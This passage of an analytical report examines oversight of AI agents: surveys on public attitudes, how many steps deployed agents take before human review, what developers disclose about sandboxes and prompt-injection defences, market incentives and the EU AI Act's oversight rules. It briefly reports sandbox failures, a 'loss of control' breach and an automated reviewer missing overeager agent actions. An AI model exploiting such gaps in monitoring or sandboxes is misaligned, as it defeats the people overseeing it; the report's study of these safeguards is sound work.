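| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% |

Chance could explain the small changes in the first two rows, but not the rise in opposition to data centres. The fall in daily use is probably also too large to be due to chance. Some attitudes were therefore already changing before the public knew about the July incident. If use is lower or opposition higher in a later wave, the incident will be only one possible reason.

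A third survey wave could detect a change of about five percentage points in support for regulation. It could not show whether respondents blamed the developers or gave them credit, because the questions do not mention safeguards. Someone might want more regulation because the sandboxes failed, or because the developers themselves warned about the risks. Researchers would need to ask what people had heard about the incidents and the pauses, and whether it had changed their trust in each company.

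The Rutgers survey of attitudes to AI in decisions about people ran from 5 July to 1 August, so it includes responses from before and after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Comparing the two groups could show whether attitudes changed, although people who respond early to an online survey may differ from those who respond late. Mother Jones refers to "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology but gives no figures. Surveys of consumer trust in agents vary too much in their questions to show whether approval fell.

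This evidence is not enough to tell whether the public credited the safeguards, blamed their failure or hardly noticed. Credit seems the least likely, because news about sandboxes and monitoring was mostly about their failures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hoped the Accord would change that. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

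Institutions responded to the incidents in different ways. The White House accepted the companies' promises to police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court has yet to test these allegations.

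## Is industry adopting these designs? Evidence across companies and the law

The frontier developers' pauses and the White House Accord concern only a handful of companies, but many other businesses build or buy agents that run on those developers' models. In late 2025, most business agents that researchers surveyed could take only a few steps before a person intervened. Since then, large companies have deployed more agents, and agents' tools can change more things. There seems to be no comparable survey from late 2026, so it is unclear whether the earlier limits have lasted.

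### How far agents go before a person intervenes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which uses 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, collected between April and November 2025. Its main results draw on the 86 surveyed systems that were in regular use or in a pilot. About a quarter of these served tens of thousands of people a day or more. Respondents could skip questions, so each result covers fewer than 86 systems.

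| Finding | Share | Number of systems or teams |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Another model checks the agent's output | 52% | 31 |
| The agent follows a workflow that the team set in advance | 80% | 20 (interviews) |

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent completes each step by itself but cannot change the order, which limits its scope. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and ran automated tests before any of its work reached live systems.

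The number of steps is a crude measure of risk, because an invoice agent can pay a fraudster in one step. The 74% figure includes experts who judge an agent's answers during development as well as people who approve its actions in daily use. An expert who only tests the invoice agent during development will not catch a bad payment once the agent is in use, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of agents had a human in the loop.

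The sample may also be unrepresentative. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks, an online course and two events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that agree to discuss their agents with researchers may be more careful than those that refuse. Even if the sample were random, 31 systems would be too few to narrow the true share beyond a range of about 57% to 86%. The researchers advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

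### Why the teams kept their agents simple

Teams limited their agents mainly because they could not make them reliable enough otherwise. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top challenge for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

A limit on steps helps because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoiled the result, it would complete 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. A person who checks the work every 10 steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own errors, so their success rate probably falls less steeply.

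Mistakes can also be hard to detect automatically. A coding agent can run a program's tests within minutes, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test cases with known answers and relied instead on expert reviews, user feedback and comparisons between versions of the agent.

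Teams also restricted what agents could access. Some agents could read a live system but not change it. For example, one wrote bug reports for engineers, who decided how to respond. Another agent had only the access rights of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed agents served a company's own staff. Interviewed teams said they had started with internal users because errors did less harm and someone could catch them quickly.

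These safeguards were partly a by-product of working on quality. The interviewed teams put quality ahead of security and expected the restricted design to provide much of the security. That gives companies a practical reason to limit agents today, but the reason will weaken if agents become more reliable. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may still last as a deliberate design choice. Research prototypes in their full survey took many more steps than deployed agents. This may be because teams tighten the limits before release, or because agents that need long unsupervised runs are seldom released.

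### What developers disclose about 30 leading agents

Customers usually cannot interview developers, so they have to rely on what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They rated the agents' autonomy on the five-level scale from operator (level 1) to observer (level 5).

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Example |
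|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 12 | Levels 1–3 | ChatGPT Agent, which can reach level 4 |
| Browser agent | 5 | Levels 4–5 | Perplexity Comet |
| Business workflow agent | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, 3–5 in use | HubSpot Breeze |

A person can be closely involved in designing a business agent but absent when it acts. HubSpot customers decide which actions need approval, and the default is to require it. But an agent can also start automatically when a record changes and work in the background without approval. This is less alarming than level 5 may sound, since HubSpot's agents mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools. Comet also works without approval once it has its instructions, but it does so on the open web, where it can encounter malicious pages.

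The next table separates safeguards that developers describe from evidence that someone has tested them.

| What the developer has made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Limits on the tools or permissions of a consumer agent | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent, as well as on its model | 4 |
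| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a bank account.

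A company that does not disclose a safeguard may still have one. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four offered substantive comments. Some companies may test their agents thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. A published safeguard may also work poorly. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions in a small test, and a customer could not have learned that from a statement that the product reviews risky actions.

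Almost all the agents relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company that buys one agent to check another may therefore get two products built on the same model, and a common-cause failure could defeat both. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed systems used more than one model, but the interviewed teams did this mainly to save money, handle speech or other kinds of data, or cope with model updates, none of which requires the models to check each other.

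The Index cannot show whether disclosure is improving, because its second edition, which appears to be the latest, used different criteria from the first and covered fewer systems in more depth. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap across AI in general. It reports that more organisations have policies on responsible AI, but that such measures are not keeping pace with deployment.

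Anthropic's usage records look more reassuring, since most of the actions its customers' agents took appeared to have some safeguard, but they count actions, whereas the Index counts products. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where one long session can involve hundreds of file edits. A few well-protected coding agents could therefore raise the share of actions with safeguards without changing the number of products that lack them.

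### More agents, with tools that can do more

Large companies are using agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The 2026 figure for large organisations comes from 595 respondents, so the 13-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance. However, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents may be unusually interested in the subject.

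The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own, but it does not measure how closely people supervise them. A company scaling an agent with a five-step limit counts the same as one scaling an agent that runs all night. The 40% is therefore evidence that agents are spreading, but only weak evidence that companies are removing safeguards.

The same survey offers weak evidence that safeguards and wide use can go together. McKinsey identified 92 respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and said it had brought significant value. Their organisations were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and 2.7 times as likely to be scaling agents other than coding agents. Human checks may help companies use more agents, or well-run companies may be more likely to do both.

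There is stronger evidence that agents' scope is widening. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents by February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein divided them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Stein measured use by downloads, with figures covering about a quarter of the tools. Tools that change something accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

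Much of this increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent that controls a browser can do almost anything its owner can do online, far more than an agent with a tool for one shop's returns. Stein found that most tools that change something support medium-stakes tasks, such as editing files, but that tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

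Downloads do not show whether anyone used a tool, or whether a person had to approve what it did. Counting only public tools also leaves out the private connections that many companies build for their own agents. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures mostly reflect programmers, who may keep a powerful tool inside a sandbox.

These findings are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, because an agent can have a tool that sends money and still stop after five steps so that a person can check its work. But the survey of step limits closed in October 2025, before Claude Code switched to automated review by default, so a survey of agents now might well find longer runs.

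### Whether the market rewards safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies have their own reasons to control AI, because a company that gives important work to an unreliable system will lose money and customers. They expect companies to use many kinds of control, including audits, monitoring and narrow access rights, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

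The interviews by Pan and colleagues support this argument, since teams accepted less capable agents in return for more control. The contrast between Cruise and Waymo also supports it to some extent, since Cruise lost its permit after concealing part of a crash, while Waymo is still expanding.

Others expect competition to have the opposite effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI can do a job more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in the process will lose ground to those that do not. Human approval is especially vulnerable because it uses the labour that agents are supposed to save. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 72% of respondents had built agents to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, while only 12% gave reducing risk as a reason.

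The invoice agent example shows when each argument holds. After the first automated check, two wrong payments remain among about 980. A manager would need nearly 33 hours to review all the payments, which would cost about £1,000 at £30 an hour. If the manager catches half of the remaining errors, that money stops one wrong payment.

| Situation | Loss the manager prevents | Cost of the manager's time |
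|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments of £500 | £500 | About £1,000 |
| Wrong payments of £5,000 | £5,000 | About £1,000 |
| Wrong payments of £500, but the agent makes half as many | £250 | About £1,000 |

A company that looks only at its own costs would keep the manager in the second case and remove the review in the others. As agents improve, review becomes less worthwhile because it prevents less harm but costs about the same. Anthropic saw a similar trend among its own staff between August and December 2025, when Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled and their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

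Safeguards that take little staff time and seldom interrupt work should last longer, because companies gain little by removing them. A bank, for example, can enforce a payment limit without anyone reading the invoices. This may be why coding companies replaced many approvals with sandboxes and automated review instead of removing every check. Companies may therefore prefer limits on scope to human approval, at least when the limits do not exclude profitable work. Airliners are an exception so far, because regulators still require a second pilot.

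The market argument is weakest when a mistake harms someone other than the company. If an agent wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the applicant loses the job, but the employer may never find out and has little financial reason to pay for a second check. Rare disasters also weaken the argument, because a company can spend less on safeguards for years before one shows their value.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

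In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues at Hugging Face propose a limit that would apply regardless of a company's costs. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank agents by how much the system decides, from a program whose output has no effect on what happens next to one that writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They oppose developing the last kind and recommend keeping people in control of the others.

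Part of their case is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews prepared for war before people checked the report against other warning systems and found the mistake. An autonomous system that acted on the first report could have started a nuclear war.

A defender of autonomy could reply that people are often poor safeguards and that firm limits on access work better. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, which a sandbox might have contained. On this view, an agent that runs for a week in a sealed sandbox may be safer than one that asks permission every minute but has access to the company's bank account. A ban on full autonomy could lead companies to add approval requests that nobody reads.

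This reply is persuasive for much everyday work, but it does not fully answer Mitchell and colleagues. They define the agents they want to prohibit as those without preset limits, so a sandboxed agent is not among them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether limits are enough without human oversight, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed that sandboxes can fail too. The false alarm of 1980 suggests that people need independent evidence to catch a system's errors. The officers had evidence from other systems, but a manager who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice has nothing to check it against.

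### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on these safeguards. The rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They would not normally cover an agent that pays a company's own bills.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

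- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it safely

This requirement is weaker than a rule that a person must approve every decision. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so an employer could comply by having someone monitor the system with the ability to intervene. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, but it cannot ensure that those people stay attentive after reviewing many cases in a day.

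The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. This makes redundancy a legal requirement, but both people may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred image.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and robust against errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, but they may also comply by other means. The article does not specify how independent a backup must be.

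None of these duties applies yet. A law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them from August 2026, according to The National Law Review. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Aircraft and cars mostly have separate rules, so the Act will have little direct effect on the number of pilots or on robotaxis. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also means many will choose their agents and reorganise their staff before the oversight duties apply.

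Illinois, in the United States, has an audit law for AI. Audits could help ensure that the safeguards companies announce have also been tested, provided that auditors try to break them. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a policy on human approval would not discover if its staff approved everything.

### What regulation people prefer

People in several countries prefer regulation that puts safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally.

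Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, people offered one proposal of each kind chose the safety one roughly six times out of ten.

| Choice | Where people had a clear preference | Exceptions |
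|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Safety in six countries, most strongly in the UK, Germany and the US | No statistically significant preference in China |
| Government or technology firms | Government in China, Germany, the UK and the US | Slight preference for firms in Brazil, none in India or South Africa |
| International or national rules | International in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK | National in China, no clear preference in the US |

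Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policies do not match public opinion, especially in the United States. American respondents favoured government authority over self-regulation, although the experiment took place before the White House Accord. The size of the mismatch is less certain. Respondents rated even the less popular proposals above the midpoint of the scale, so many people may accept several kinds of regulation.

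The experiment does not show which safeguards people want the law to require. "Safety" could mean a second check, a narrow scope or a ban, and the proposals did not include the cost of any of these. People may want more safety in general but not want to wait while someone approves their own agent's purchases. In the workplace, where many companies are now introducing agents, respondents had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by technology firms.
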